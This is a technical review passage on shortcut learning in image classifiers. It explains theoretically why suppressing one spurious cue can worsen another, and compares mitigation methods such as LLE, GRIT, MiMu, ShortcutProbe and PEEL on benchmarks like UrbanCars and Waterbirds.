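The gaps on UrbanCars may widen because the network gives the remaining cue more weight, or only because the cue that training suppressed no longer helps it. The gaps alone cannot show which happened, and Li and colleagues left a theory of the effect to future work. An older paper explains how weight can move between cues, and a newer one explains how a gap can widen while the weights stay the same.

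### Weight can move to the remaining cue

*Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately* (Khani and Liang, 2020) studies linear regression, where a model predicts a number by multiplying each input by a weight and adding the results. The model has more inputs than training examples, so many sets of weights fit the examples exactly. Gradient descent starting from zero finds the set with the smallest sum of squared weights. The same kind of preference for small weights leads classifiers to the maximum-margin solution.

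Their example has three core inputs and two cues:

$$y = 2z_1 + 2z_2 + 2z_3, \qquad s_1 = z_1 - 3z_2, \qquad s_2 = z_1 - 3z_3 .$$

The only training example has z₁ = 1 and z₂ = z₃ = 0, so both cues equal 1 and the target is 2. Because z₂ and z₃ are zero, training gives them no weight. The other weights must satisfy

$$w_{\text{core}} + w_1 + w_2 = 2 ,$$

where w_core is the weight on z₁. The smallest solution divides the total equally, with ⅔ on each. If we remove the second cue, the condition becomes w_core + w₁ = 2 and the smallest solution is 1 and 1. The weight on the first cue has risen from ⅔ to 1, although nothing about that cue has changed.

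Whether this does harm depends on the new example:

| New example | Correct value | Prediction with both cues | Prediction with the first cue only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only z₂ is 1 (first cue is −3, second is 0) | 2 | −2 | −3 |
| Only z₃ is 1 (first cue is 0, second is −3) | 2 | −2 | 0 |

Removing the second cue reduces the error from 4 to 2 where that cue was misleading, but increases it from 4 to 5 where the first cue is misleading.

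Khani and Liang also derive a general formula. With two cues, the weight on the first is

$$w_1 = \frac{r_1 - c\,w_2}{1 + b_1},$$

where r₁ measures how strongly the first cue is related to the target in the training data, c how much the two cues overlap there, and b₁ the strength of the first cue. In the example r₁ = 2, c = 1 and b₁ = 1, which gives (2 − ⅔)/2 = ⅔ with both cues and 2/2 = 1 with one. If the overlap is zero, removing the second cue leaves the first one's weight unchanged. If the overlap is negative and the second cue has a positive weight, removing it lowers the first one's weight. So even in this model, one cue's removal does not always strengthen another. Two shortcuts that predict the same label will usually overlap positively, however.

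The core weight also rises from ⅔ to 1, so the cue gains nothing relative to the core feature. Suppose we use the same weights for classification, with the sign of the sum deciding the label, and the first cue points the wrong way. With both cues, the sum is ⅔ − ⅔ + ⅔ = ⅔, which gives the correct label. With only the first, it is 1 − 1 = 0, a tie. The sum would also be zero if the two remaining weights had stayed at ⅔, so the classifier loses the correct answer because the second cue no longer contributes, not because the first cue's weight has grown.

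### The CelebA test

Khani and Liang then tested a small two-layer network on CelebA, with 1,000 labelled photographs for training. The task was to predict whether a person was wearing lipstick. Besides the photograph, the network received separate inputs for hair colour and for whether the person wore earrings. To remove the hair-colour cue, the researchers left out its input, although the hair was still visible in the photograph. They averaged 50 runs. (The paper's table calls the earrings a necklace in places, but its figures match those of an earlier experiment with earrings.)

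| | Hair colour and earrings | Earrings only |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 83.9% | 83.5% |
| Correct for both values of the earrings input | 68.5% | 66.7% |
| People with earrings but no lipstick | 37.0% | 33.3% |
| People with lipstick but no earrings | 81.8% | 79.6% |
| People with both | 94.2% | 95.0% |
| People with neither | 85.0% | 85.4% |

The difference between the first two rows is the share of photographs that the network classifies correctly only if the earrings input has its true value. This share grew from 15.4% to 16.8% when the hair-colour input was missing. Accuracy fell in both groups where earrings and lipstick disagree and rose slightly in both groups where they agree, as we would expect if the network relied more on earrings.

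The effect is small, and the test does not prove that the weight on earrings grew. Changing the earrings input can reverse more predictions either because the model gives earrings more weight or because the hair-colour input is no longer there to offset them. The small training set may also matter. On another of the paper's datasets, pairs of handwritten digits, removing a cue affected accuracy less as the training set grew. With enough data, the examples determine more of the weights, and the preference for small weights has less influence.

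### A helpful cue can stop helping

Alavi studies a linear classifier with unlimited data, where this preference for small weights has no effect. Each example has one core feature and several cues, and each of them indicates the correct label with a fixed probability. Given the label, the cues are independent of one another. Alavi neutralises a cue by replacing its value with a random one in every training example.

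The core feature defines the label, but a network may not read it perfectly. Suppose its reading of the car in an UrbanCars-like dataset is right 90% of the time, while the background and the object each match the label 95% of the time. When pieces of evidence are independent in this way, their log-odds add up. A feature that is right with probability p contributes

$$s = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

to the score of whichever label it indicates. That is 2.20 for the car and 2.94 for each cue. A neutralised cue is right half the time, so it contributes ln 1 = 0.

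For a group whose core feature indicates the correct label, the margin is the score for the correct label minus the score for the wrong one:

$$M = s_{\text{core}} + \sum_{\text{agreeing cues}} s_j - \sum_{\text{conflicting cues}} s_j ,$$

where the sums leave out neutralised cues. The classifier gets the group right exactly when M is above zero.

| Group | Neither cue neutralised | Object neutralised | Both neutralised |
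|---|---|---|---|
| Both cues agree with the label | 8.09 | 5.14 | 2.20 |
| Only the object conflicts | 2.20 | 5.14 | 2.20 |
| Only the background conflicts | 2.20 | −0.75 | 2.20 |
| Both conflict | −3.69 | −0.75 | 2.20 |

When only the background conflicts, the object and the car together outweigh it, and the classifier is correct by a margin of 2.20. Neutralising the object removes 2.94 from that margin, leaving −0.75, so the classifier makes an error. The weight on the background has not changed, because in this model each weight depends only on how reliable its own feature is.

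The group where both cues conflict improves from −3.69 to −0.75 but is still wrong, and the change increases the number of failing groups from one to two.

In general, neutralising a cue that agrees with the label changes a group from right to wrong if and only if

$$0 < M \le s_j ,$$

where M is the margin before the change and s_j is the contribution of the neutralised cue. With two cues of which one conflicts, this means that the core feature must contribute no more than the conflicting cue, but enough to outweigh it with the other cue's help. If the network could read the car correctly 97% of the time, the car would contribute 3.48. Neutralising the object would then lower the margin from 3.48 to 0.53, and the group would still be right.

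A surplus of one label has a similar effect. In a dataset where 21% of the birds are waterbirds, the correct label for every waterbird starts about 1.3 behind in log-odds, so the model can misclassify a waterbird in a case where it would classify a landbird correctly.

The lowest margin belongs to the group where every remaining cue conflicts:

$$M_{\min} = s_{\text{core}} - \sum_{\text{remaining cues}} s_j .$$

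Neutralising any cue removes a term from that sum, so the lowest margin always rises and worst-group accuracy never falls. But as the example shows, worst-group accuracy may not improve until the core feature outweighs all the remaining cues combined. A cue that was right only 80% of the time would contribute 1.39, and one such cue could safely stay in the data but two could not.

The rule also implies that once a cue no longer affects the score, two groups that differ only in that cue must have the same accuracy. On UrbanCars, ERM scored 82.2% when only the background misled and 28.8% when both cues did. With object labels, subsampling scored 32.9% and 30.7% on these groups, and domain-independent training scored 58.1% and 58.4%. Neutralising the object brings the two accuracies together, so the higher one falls as the lower one rises. Background labels had the same effect on the other pair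 of groups.

The rule does not determine where between the two starting figures the groups will meet. With subsampling, they met near the lower one. The network trained on only 800 images, so it may have learned less about the cars, but it may also have given the background more weight.

Alavi proves the same additive rule for the maximum-margin classifier when every feature is perfectly reliable in training. Each feature's contribution is then the square of its size. With a core feature of size 1 and cues of size 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, the margin is 1 + 0.81 − 0.64 − 0.49 = 0.68 when the second and third cues conflict with the core feature. Neutralising the first cue removes the 0.81 and lowers the margin to −0.13.

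In this case the remaining weights do grow when we scale them all to length 1 as a set. The weight on the second cue rises from 0.467 to 0.548, and the core weight rises by the same proportion, about 17%, as in Khani and Liang's example. Multiplying all the remaining weights by the same positive number cannot change which label scores higher, so the new error again comes from losing the first cue's contribution.

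### How well the rule predicts

The theory comes from a single-author preprint and covers only linear classifiers. Alavi first tested it on data generated from the model itself, which checks the algebra and the effect of limited data but not how real networks behave. Across 200 random versions of the model, each with three cues and 100,000 training examples, the rule predicted 813 cases in which neutralising a cue would lower a group's accuracy, and accuracy fell in 98.4% of them.

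When he edited half of the training inputs instead of all of them, only 35% of the predicted falls occurred. A cue that matches the label 95% of the time in one half of the data and 50% in the other still matches it 72.5% of the time overall. It then adds about 0.97 to the margin, which would raise it from −0.75 to 0.22 in our example, so the group would stay correct. (This treats the half-edited cue as independent of the others, which is only approximately true.) An incomplete fix can therefore avoid harming one group, but it leaves some of the original shortcut in place.

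The next test used photographs of cats and dogs from CIFAR-10. Alavi added four cues to each image: a corner patch, a colour tint, a border and a faint striped pattern. Each cue matched the label 95% of the time. He trained a ResNet-18 from scratch for every combination of neutralised cues and tested each network on every combination of conflicting cues. With ERM, the network scored 99.2% on new images from the training distribution and 0% on the worst group. Neutralising all four cues raised worst-group accuracy to 70.9%.

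This gave 512 comparisons, each with one more neutral cue than before. Over five runs, accuracy changed significantly in 72.5% of the comparisons, and 97.6% of those changes were in the predicted direction. When the newly neutral cue agreed with the label and another active cue conflicted with the label, accuracy fell by an average of 32.7 points. Worst-group accuracy never fell by as much as a point.

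One prediction of the intact-core rule failed. Neutralising an agreeing cue should make no difference to a group whose conflicting cues are all neutral already, but these groups lost 8.5 points on average, mostly when Alavi neutralised the last of the four cues. The network could not distinguish a cat from a dog in some photographs, and had classified them correctly only because the remaining cues agreed with the label. Removing a predictive cue ordinarily lowers accuracy when the core feature is hard to read.

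The third test used his two-cue version of Waterbirds. Neutralising either the background or the watermark lowered accuracy by a few points when the other cue was misleading. Measuring every change to the set of neutral cues in each of the four groups gave 16 comparisons. Accuracy moved in the predicted direction in all 16, consistently by at least one point in 12 of them and by less in the other four.

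But the rule did not predict the size of these changes. Alavi estimated that the bird contributed about 4.7 to the average score and the two cues about 3.5 combined, so every group should have stayed correct. The new errors came from individual photographs whose birds were harder to recognise than average. When he applied the rule to each image in the CIFAR data, using the measured effect of each cue, its predictions correlated with the actual changes in accuracy at 0.85.

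Editing only half of the inputs mattered much less for these networks than in the simulations. On the two-cue Waterbirds, networks with the watermark neutralised lost 5.3 points when the background was misleading, compared with 5.7 with full editing. The average CIFAR loss was 29.9 points, compared with 32.7 with full editing. One likely reason is that the networks, unlike the half-edited simulations, were also trained with a penalty for giving an image and its edited copy different predictions. The penalty discourages the network from using a neutralised cue even on unedited images.

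### Measuring weight and lost help separately

Whether accuracy rises or falls is weak evidence of why it changed. If neutralising the background makes a network worse on images with misleading watermarks, the network may be relying more on the watermark, or it may have lost background information that helped it classify those images correctly. To tell these apart, we can change only one cue in an image, such as the watermark, and measure how much the score behind the network's predicted label changes. If the score changes more after the background has been neutralised than it did before, this suggests that the network has shifted weight to the watermark. If accuracy falls but the score changes by the same amount as before, the cause is the loss of helpful background information.

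Alavi measured this on the two-cue Waterbirds dataset, using a ResNet-50 and CLIP, an image network that OpenAI trained on captioned pictures. He retrained either the whole CLIP network or only its last layer.

| Network | Remaining cue | Effect on score, before and after | Accuracy when only this cue misleads, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Watermark | 2.6 → 3.3 | 97.3% → 93.5% |
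| | Background | 4.4 → 5.0 | 91.9% → 86.2% |
| CLIP, whole network | Watermark | 2.6 → 4.0 | 98.4% → 94.8% |
| | Background | 2.6 → 4.1 | 96.2% → 90.1% |
| CLIP, last layer only | Watermark | 5.6 → 4.9 | 96.2% → 89.5% |
| | Background | 5.5 → 5.6 | 94.5% → 84.2% |

"Before" means ordinary training, and "after" means training with the other cue neutralised. The last two rows are the clearest evidence for lost help, because accuracy dropped further than in either of the other networks even though the watermark's effect on the score fell and the background's hardly changed. In the first four rows the remaining cue's effect grew, so weight may also have shifted to that cue.

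That growth is hard to interpret because the overall size of a network's scores varies between training runs, which is why Alavi warns against comparing raw values across them. The relevant comparison is between the cue's effect and the core feature's. In the one ResNet-50 run for which he gives a full log, neutralising the background raised the average effect of editing the watermark by 9%, from 1.54 to 1.68, but the effect of pasting in a bird of the other type rose by a third, from 9.4 to 12.5. The watermark therefore lost influence relative to the bird.

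On the CIFAR images, the remaining cues had an average effect of 5.27, slightly less than the 5.50 under ERM, so the large drops in accuracy there do not seem to depend on a general increase in their weight.

One of the five CIFAR runs does show a cue gaining weight. After ordinary training, that network hardly used the striped pattern. Changing the pattern moved its score by 0.08, compared with 2.9 to 4.9 for the other three cues. After Alavi neutralised those three and retrained the network, changing the pattern moved the score by 2.97. The other cues had apparently kept the network from learning the pattern, as gradient starvation would predict. When the pattern is misleading, the retrained network's accuracy would depend on a shortcut that an audit of the original network could easily have missed.

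A drop in accuracy in the group where every cue misleads is a simpler warning sign, and checking for it does not require the scores. Lost help alone cannot cause such a drop. In all eight UrbanCars experiments with labels for one cue, accuracy in that group rose, which is consistent with this. With CutMix it fell from 28.4% to 10.1%, so CutMix must have changed the balance between the cues and the car.

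Counting how often predictions change is less informative than measuring the score, but it can still show that a wider gap does not mean greater reliance overall. In Alavi's rerun of UrbanCars, JTT widened the object gap, but swapping the object changed 13.7% of the JTT network's predictions, compared with 18.0% under ERM.

### Networks learn the cues at different times

An ERM network trained on UrbanCars learns the background first and the object slightly later, so the groups that JTT and EIIL infer from an initial model depend on when its training stops. Li and colleagues found that after one epoch, the network's predictions mostly followed the background and matched the car type only 55.2% of the time (chance is 50%). After two epochs, they followed the background and the object about equally and matched the car type 63.4% of the time.

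A simplified case shows why the first pass leads to one-sided mitigation. Suppose the first model looks only at the background. It then misclassifies the 400 training images, out of 8,000, in which the background is misleading. The object agrees with the label in 380 of those 400. If we include each of the 400 images 19 times, they balance the other 7,600, and the background no longer predicts the label. But the object still agrees with the label in 95% of the images in each half.

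The result is much like balancing the data with background labels alone. The second model can no longer use the background to compensate when the object misleads, and it may also give the object more weight. The order of learning therefore explains which cue the method suppresses, but the other shortcut gets worse for the same reasons as before.

The order of learning does not explain why the two-pass methods, JTT and EIIL, mitigated mainly the object shortcut. Agreement with each cue on validation images may be too coarse a measure to predict which training images end up in the inferred groups.

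Alavi found a similar order in one run on the two-cue Waterbirds. His procedure for finding shortcuts from a network's mistakes identified the watermark only after he neutralised the background. A search that stops after one round can therefore miss a cue if a stronger one hides its effects.

### An augmentation can make another cue more visible

The remaining explanation is that an augmentation meant to weaken one cue in the training images may leave another intact while making the rest of the image harder to use. Li and colleagues suggest that repainting ImageNet photographs leaves the watermarks on cartons intact in this way.

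Greater visibility can increase reliance on a cue, as it did with the strong and faint digits in Tsoy and Konstantinov's experiments. But Li and colleagues support the idea about watermarks with example images, not by measuring how visible the watermarks were before and after repainting.

In their other figures, the network trained entirely on repainted images was more sensitive than the ERM network to the watermark on cartons, but less sensitive to it overall. Adding a watermark to photographs of cartons raised the average probability of "carton" by 50.1 points in the network trained on repainted images and by 42.5 points in the ERM network. Over all 1,000 classes, the increases were 4.9 and 7.6 points, respectively.

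Repainting could also have increased the carton effect by making texture less useful. A network may then depend more on whatever else identifies a carton, even if the watermark is no easier to see. When Li and colleagues retrained only the last layer, swapping backgrounds increased the carton effect by three images, the same as repainting, although swapping should leave a watermark over the object about as visible as before.

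To separate the two explanations, researchers could repaint the carton photographs without their watermarks, then add the watermarks back at their original contrast. If the network still became more sensitive to the watermarks, the cause could not be that repainting had made them easier to see.

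## Can several shortcuts be mitigated at once?

When Li and colleagues gave their methods labels for both cues in UrbanCars, none of them made either shortcut worse. The obvious remedy for several shortcuts is therefore to label them all, but every two-valued cue doubles the number of groups. With a two-valued label and k such cues, there are 2^(k+1) groups. If each cue agrees with the label 95% of the time, independently of the others, then all of them mislead in a share 0.05^k of each class. UrbanCars has 4,000 training images per class, which gives these expected numbers:

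| Cues | Groups | Images per class where every cue misleads | Images per class needed to get ten of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 200 | 200 |
| 2 | 8 | 10 | 4,000 |
| 3 | 16 | 0.5 | 80,000 |
| 4 | 32 | 0.025 | 1.6 million |

The second row is UrbanCars, and the fourth is Alavi's set of cat and dog photographs, which has four artificial cues and 4,000 training images per class. On this dataset, group DRO reached a worst-group accuracy of only 34.4% and last-layer retraining reached 43.6%, although both used group labels. Randomising all four cues in the training images gave a worst-group accuracy of 70.9%.

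A better optimiser does not solve this. Multi-objective optimisation, for example, treats each group's loss as a separate goal and looks for a training step that lowers them all. Suppose two groups have gradients (3, 1) and (−1, 1). A small step against their average, (1, 1), lowers the first group's loss but leaves the second's unchanged. A step against (0, 1), which gives the second gradient three times the weight of the first, lowers both equally. This can prevent training from lowering one group's loss by raising another's, but a group with no training examples has no gradient to include.

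Mitigating k cues by editing the images takes k kinds of edit, rather than 2^(k+1) groups with enough examples in each, because an edit such as swapping the background works on any training image.

### One classifier for each kind of change

Li and colleagues' own method, Last Layer Ensemble (LLE), uses such edits. Someone has to say how many shortcuts there are and of what kind, and design an augmentation against each, but nobody has to label the cues in the training images. Because an augmentation against one shortcut may leave another intact or make it more visible, LLE trains a separate classifier for each:

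1. Make altered copies of the training images, with one kind of alteration for each shortcut, and keep the originals as a further kind.
2. Run all the images through one shared network, up to its last layer.
3. Train a separate last layer on each kind of image.
4. Train one more layer, a switch, to recognise which kind of alteration an image has.
5. For a new image, combine the scores of the separate last layers, giving more weight to those that match what the switch detects.

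If the shared network is also being trained, LLE blocks the switch's gradient from reaching it. Otherwise the network would learn to encode the cues it should ignore.

On UrbanCars, the alterations swap backgrounds and objects between the two classes. The table compares LLE with ERM and domain-independent training. Of the methods given labels for both cues, domain-independent training had the smallest gap when both cues were misleading.

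| | Accuracy on training mix | Background gap | Object gap | Gap when both mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 97.6% | −15.3 | −11.2 | −69.2 |
| Domain-independent, labels for both cues | 89.0% | −2.2 | −1.0 | +0.4 |
| LLE | 96.7% | −2.1 | −2.7 | −5.9 |

LLE has the larger gap when both cues mislead, but it classifies more of those images correctly (90.8% against 89.4%). UrbanCars suits LLE well because its images are composites, so backgrounds and objects are easy to swap. LLE also used validation labels for both cues to decide when to stop training.

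On ImageNet, Li and colleagues combined augmentations against watermarks, texture and background, and also tested LLE with parts removed:

| | Watermark gap | Rise on cartons | Texture gap | Background gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | −25.40 | +30 | −69.43 | −5.19 |
| One last layer, all augmentations | −6.71 | +18 | −66.81 | −5.08 |
| Separate last layers, no switch | −17.77 | +36 | −66.45 | −4.81 |
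| LLE | −6.18 | +10 | −61.00 | −3.82 |

A single last layer trained on all the augmentations already beat ERM in every column, so applying them together seems to avoid most of the trade-off. The separate layers mainly help with texture. Without the switch, the ensemble did worse than the single layer on watermarks and worse than ERM on cartons (by three images).

### Learning what to ignore from pairs

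*GRIT* uses pairs of images that share the core content but differ in a cue, such as the same car in front of two backgrounds. Nobody has to label the cue, but there must be pairs for every cue that the model should ignore. The method works on the features of a network that is already trained:

1. Compute the difference δ between the features of the two images in each pair.
2. Average the products δδᵀ over all k pairs to get a covariance matrix, which shows the directions in which the pairs differ most.
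3. Remove the r strongest directions from the features of every training image.
4. Fit a classifier to what remains.

In symbols, with u₁ to u_r the strongest directions and z an image's features,

$$\Sigma = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\delta_j\delta_j^{\top}, \qquad z' = z - \sum_{a=1}^{r} u_a\,(u_a^{\top} z).$$

An invented example shows why every cue needs its own pairs. Suppose the three features represent the car, the background and the object. Two background pairs have differences (0.1, 2, 0) and (−0.1, 2, 0), where the 0.1 is noise. The strengths along the three features are then 0.01, 4 and 0. Removing one direction removes the background, but removing a second removes the car and leaves the object. If we add two object pairs with differences (0.1, 0, 1) and (−0.1, 0, 1), the strengths become 0.01, 2 and 0.5, and removing two directions removes the background and the object but keeps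 the car.

*GRIT* tests this on UrbanCars with 256 pairs and CLIP features. It chooses its settings, including r, using validation data with group labels.

| Pairs | Only background misleads | Only object misleads | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (ERM) | 45.4% | 76.0% | 20.4% |
| 256 background pairs | 88.5% | 68.4% | 56.7% |
| 256 object pairs | 53.9% | 94.1% | 43.8% |
| 128 of each | 79.1% | 85.1% | 71.9% |

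The trade-off appears in only one direction. Background pairs lowered accuracy by 7.6 points when the object was misleading, but object pairs raised accuracy by 8.5 points when the background was misleading. The mixed pairs outperformed ERM in every column, although accuracy with each misleading cue was higher when all 256 pairs varied that cue.

In the theory in *GRIT*, the error in the estimated directions shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of pairs and grows with the noise relative to the cue that the pairs show least strongly. Thousands of extra background pairs would therefore do little to improve the estimate for an object cue that appears in only a few pairs. The theory assumes that the unreliable information lies along straight directions in the features, which may not hold in a given network.

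### Methods that are not told the shortcuts

Regularisation applies one penalty to every feature, so it might reduce reliance on several unknown shortcuts at once. Hong, Papanikolaou and Parbhoo (2025) show in *Do Regularization Methods for Shortcut Mitigation Work As Intended?* that it can also suppress core features. They divide a linear model's inputs into known causes of the outcome, unknown causes and shortcuts. Since nobody can tell unknown causes from shortcuts in advance, the standard penalties fall on both.

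L1 and L2 penalties can both shift weight from core features to a shortcut. Suppose the outcome is the sum of two unknown causes (the core features), and a shortcut happens to equal that sum in training. A weight of 1 on each cause fits the data perfectly, and so does a weight of 1 on the shortcut alone. The L1 penalty, which adds up the sizes of the weights, is 2 for the first solution and 1 for the second, so it favors the shortcut. Among perfect fits, the L2 penalty, which adds up the squares of the weights, is smallest with ⅓ on each cause and ⅔ on the shortcut.

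Hong and colleagues found much the same in simulations. The penalties worked when the shortcut correlated only with known causes, but when it correlated with unknown causes, L1 put all the weight on the shortcut. L2 also increased reliance on the shortcut in that test, which contradicts their proposition that it cannot. Their proof shows that L2 shrinks the weights along the main directions of the data, but the weight on a single feature can still grow.

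The researchers also tried predicting how long patients stay in intensive care, using data with ten artificial shortcuts derived from the answer. These shortcuts proved difficult to remove. On the sentence pairs of MultiNLI, penalties strong enough to reduce reliance on the shortcut also harmed accuracy. One variant, causal effect regularisation, did well in the simulations by penalising each feature according to its estimated causal effect. But the researchers had set these estimates to 0.001 for the shortcut and 1 for every other feature, which effectively identified the shortcut in advance.

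MiMu, the method that Zhao and colleagues propose, is also not told the shortcuts, but it works only with transformers. These networks use attention weights to decide how much each word or patch of an image contributes. MiMu trains two of them:

1. Train a source model with an extra penalty on confident wrong answers, because shortcuts tend to make a model overconfident.
2. Train a target model on the labels and on the source model's output probabilities, while hiding a random 10% of the image patches, or 20% of the words, from its attention.
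3. Pull the target's attention on the remaining positions towards the source's, so that it does not settle on another strong shortcut there.
4. Adjust the target's output probabilities to match how often it is right.

MiMu raised accuracy on Zhao and colleagues' watermarked ImageNet-9 from 77.1% to 80.2% with random backgrounds, from 73.6% to 80.4% with random watermarks, and from 74.2% to 78.7% with both. None of the nine other methods they tried gained more than 0.6 points on any of these tests. Most of MiMu's gain came from the source model, which alone scored 79.5%, 80.7% and 77.9%. Zhao and colleagues did not test MiMu on UrbanCars.

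MiMu's results were less favourable on a language test of whether two questions that share most of their words have the same meaning. MiMu raised accuracy on pairs with different meanings from 23.2% to 54.6%, but lowered it on true duplicates from 85.2% to 69.8%. Part of the gain may come from answering "duplicate" less often.

Zheng, Ye and Zhang (2025), in *ShortcutProbe*, look for shortcuts in what a model's mistakes have in common with its correct answers. If a network calls both a waterbird and a landbird "waterbird", whatever the two images share cannot define the class. The method needs new images with class labels but no group labels:

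1. Train a network with ERM, then select held-out images on which it is confident, including some with high losses.
2. Find a small set of directions in the network's features that lead its last layer to the same answer for images of different classes.
3. Refit the last layer so that it classifies the images correctly but does badly when it receives only the features along those directions.

On CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays grouped by race and gender, this raised worst-group accuracy from 22.0% to 75.0%. Last-layer retraining with class labels alone reached 72.7%, so most of the gain did not require the search for shortcuts. Zheng and colleagues found that even randomly chosen directions helped. Six directions worked best, which matches CheXpert's six spurious attributes, but those attributes are combinations of three racial categories and two genders, not six separate cues.

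### Testing suspected cues by editing the image

PEEL, Alavi's method, checks whether a network uses a suspected cue before training against it. The name stands for Propose, Edit, Evaluate, Learn:

1. Propose edits that should not affect the label, such as replacing the background or removing a watermark.
2. Apply them, and have an automatic checker reject any that changed the object itself.
3. Measure how much each kind of edit changes the network's score, compared with edits that should make no difference, such as a slight crop.
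4. Inspect a random sample of the accepted edits and discard any kind with too many bad ones.
5. Retrain on the edited images, with a penalty for giving an image and its edited copy different predictions.
6. Repeat until no proposed edit changes the score more than the harmless ones do.

In the basic version, a person supplies the list of edits. A second version derives them from the network's mistakes. A vision-language model captions the images that are difficult for the network and those it classifies most confidently, and a language model turns the differences into hypotheses, such as "the background is a forest". Either a library of exact operations or an image generator then makes the edits.

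The harmless edits in step 3 need care, because a large edit can change the score even if it leaves the cue alone. Alavi's test, using the comparison he had planned, wrongly confirmed 10 of 30 placebo edits, such as swapping one forest for another. Comparing each edit with a placebo of the same type eliminated the false confirmations, but he made this correction after seeing the failure.

### Results under one protocol

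These figures don't show which of the three methods is best, because they come from different set-ups and Alavi tested neither GRIT nor LLE. ERM's worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars is similar in *GRIT* (20.4%) and Alavi's experiments (20.0%). But when only the background misleads, ERM's accuracy is 45.4% in *GRIT* and about 90% in Alavi's experiments, because *GRIT* fits a classifier to frozen CLIP features and Alavi trains a whole ResNet-50. LLE's gaps come from a third set-up.

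He did run several others under his own protocol, with these worst-group accuracies:

| Method | What it is given | Waterbirds | UrbanCars | CelebA | Spawrious, one-to-one | Spawrious, many-to-many |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | Nothing extra | 74.1% | 20.0% | 44.8% | 55.1% | 34.1% |
| ShortcutProbe | Validation data with class labels | 85.6% | 88.5% | 82.4% | 55.1% | 32.7% |
| JTT | Validation data with group labels | 80.6% | 71.2% | 49.8% | 53.7% | 26.6% |
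| Last-layer retraining | Validation data with group labels | 92.2% | 86.9% | 89.9% | 71.9% | 44.1% |
| Group DRO | Training data with group labels | 86.3% | 80.5% | 87.6% | 80.1% | 40.2% |
| PEEL, exact edits | A list of exact edits | 94.0% | 94.1% | – | – | – |
| PEEL, generated edits | An image generator and a checker | 80.0% | 72.0% | 42.8% | 73.2% | 46.5% |

ShortcutProbe reached 88.5% on UrbanCars, which is high for a method without group labels. However, the cues in the UrbanCars validation set are balanced, so they do not predict the label. A last layer fitted to such data is unlikely to rely on them, whatever else the method does. On Spawrious, ShortcutProbe did no better than ERM.

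PEEL's 94.1% on UrbanCars depends on exact edits. The version that starts from the network's mistakes scored the same, but only when it could choose from a library containing the operations used to build the benchmark. Such a library usually doesn't exist for real photographs. Alavi says this experiment tests whether the method can select the right operation, not whether it can discover a new one.

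With generated edits, PEEL improved on ERM in five of six benchmarks. On the sixth, the two-cue Waterbirds, it scored 78.9% against 66.5%. It scored well below PEEL with exact edits wherever both kinds of edit were available, and on UrbanCars it also scored lower than group DRO, last-layer retraining and ShortcutProbe. Its three UrbanCars runs ranged from 64.8% to 76.8%. The generator seldom damaged the object, but only 14% to 43% of the accepted edits changed the type of background.

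On CelebA, generated edits did not help. In one run, the inspection step discarded the edit that changed gender directly and kept only a beard edit and an irrelevant one. In the other two runs, it left no edits to train on.

### When an edit changes the object

A checker can also accept an edit that alters the core feature. If the editor turns a waterbird into a landbird but the label remains "waterbird", training on the image teaches the network to ignore the bird. Any cue that the edits do not cover then becomes relatively more useful.

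Alavi works out how many such errors his linear model can tolerate. Let p be how often the core feature indicates the correct label, and δ the share of accepted edits that reverse it. After training on those edits, the core feature appears to be right with probability

$$p_\delta = p(1-\delta) + (1-p)\,\delta .$$

Suppose p is 97% and one cue that matches the label 95% of the time remains uncovered. The core feature outweighs the cue only while p_δ stays above 95%, so the limit is

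$$\delta^{*} = \frac{0.97-0.95}{2\times 0.97-1} \approx 2.1\% .$$

If the edits cover every cue, p_δ only has to stay above 50%, and the limit rises to 50%. Edits that cover only some cues therefore require a much more reliable checker.

The two-cue Waterbirds dataset shows this difference. Alavi deliberately pasted the wrong type of bird into some training images without changing their labels. When the edits covered only the background, a 5% rate of bad edits lowered worst-group accuracy from 93.4% to 63.4%. When they covered both cues, accuracy was still 85.9% at a 10% rate, and 96.9% without the penalty for inconsistent predictions. On bad edits, that penalty trains the network to treat the two types of bird as equivalent. Alavi's predicted limits were too high because he had not accounted for the surplus of landbirds. Corrected limits of 3% and 21% fit the results, but he derived the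 correction after seeing the results.

In the extreme case, a single bad edit can reduce worst-group accuracy to zero. Suppose an uncovered watermark matches the label in every training image. If an edit turns a waterbird into a landbird, the image still has the waterbird watermark and the waterbird label. It then has the same features as a real landbird with a misleading watermark, so a classifier that fits the bad edit will misclassify that landbird. In a simulation with 1,000 training points, worst-group accuracy fell to zero as soon as the linear classifier fitted one bad edit. One genuine example with a misleading watermark would have restored some weight to the bird. The accuracy of deep networks declined more gradually.

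The inspection step is meant to catch this. On the two-cue Waterbirds, it rejected all 50 sampled bird swaps as bad, and PEEL reached 98.2%, compared with 85.6% without inspection. Another method in Alavi's comparison trained a network to generate the edits and used CLIP to check them. The network learned to paint over the object, and CLIP accepted 79% to 92% of those edits. Worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars was 24.0%, hardly better than ERM.

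Inspection also allows a guarantee of a limited kind. Leaving out allowances for sampling error, the classifier's error under the shifts that the edits represent is at most

$$\text{ordinary error} + \max_t \frac{\Gamma_t}{1-\delta_t},$$

where Γ_t is how often accepted edits of type t change the prediction and δ_t is the share of them that are bad. On the two-cue Waterbirds the full bound was 7.8% to 8.9%, while the measured error was 1.6% to 1.8%. It assumes that the checker does not favour some images over others, and it covers one edit at a time. It says nothing about a shortcut that nobody thought to edit.

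### When some shortcuts can stay

Under the additive rule, mitigation can leave some shortcuts uncovered as long as the core feature outweighs all of them combined.

Suppose the core feature is right 97% of the time, which contributes 3.48, and three cues match the label 95%, 80% and 75% of the time, which contributes 2.94, 1.39 and 1.10. The cues total 5.43, so the model fails on the group where all three mislead. Covering the strongest cue fixes this by reducing the total to 2.49, below the core feature's 3.48. Covering only one of the weaker cues leaves more than 4, which is still too high. Covering the strongest cues first always gives the smallest sufficient set.

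The same condition explains why covering only some of the cues worked much better in one of Alavi's experiments than in another. On the two-cue Waterbirds, where a pretrained network recognises birds well, covering only the background achieved most of the gain in worst-group accuracy from covering both cues. In the photographs of cats and dogs, each of the four cues predicted the label better than the animal features the network could extract. Covering all but the colour tint gave a worst-group accuracy of only 20.5%, compared with 70.9% for covering all four.

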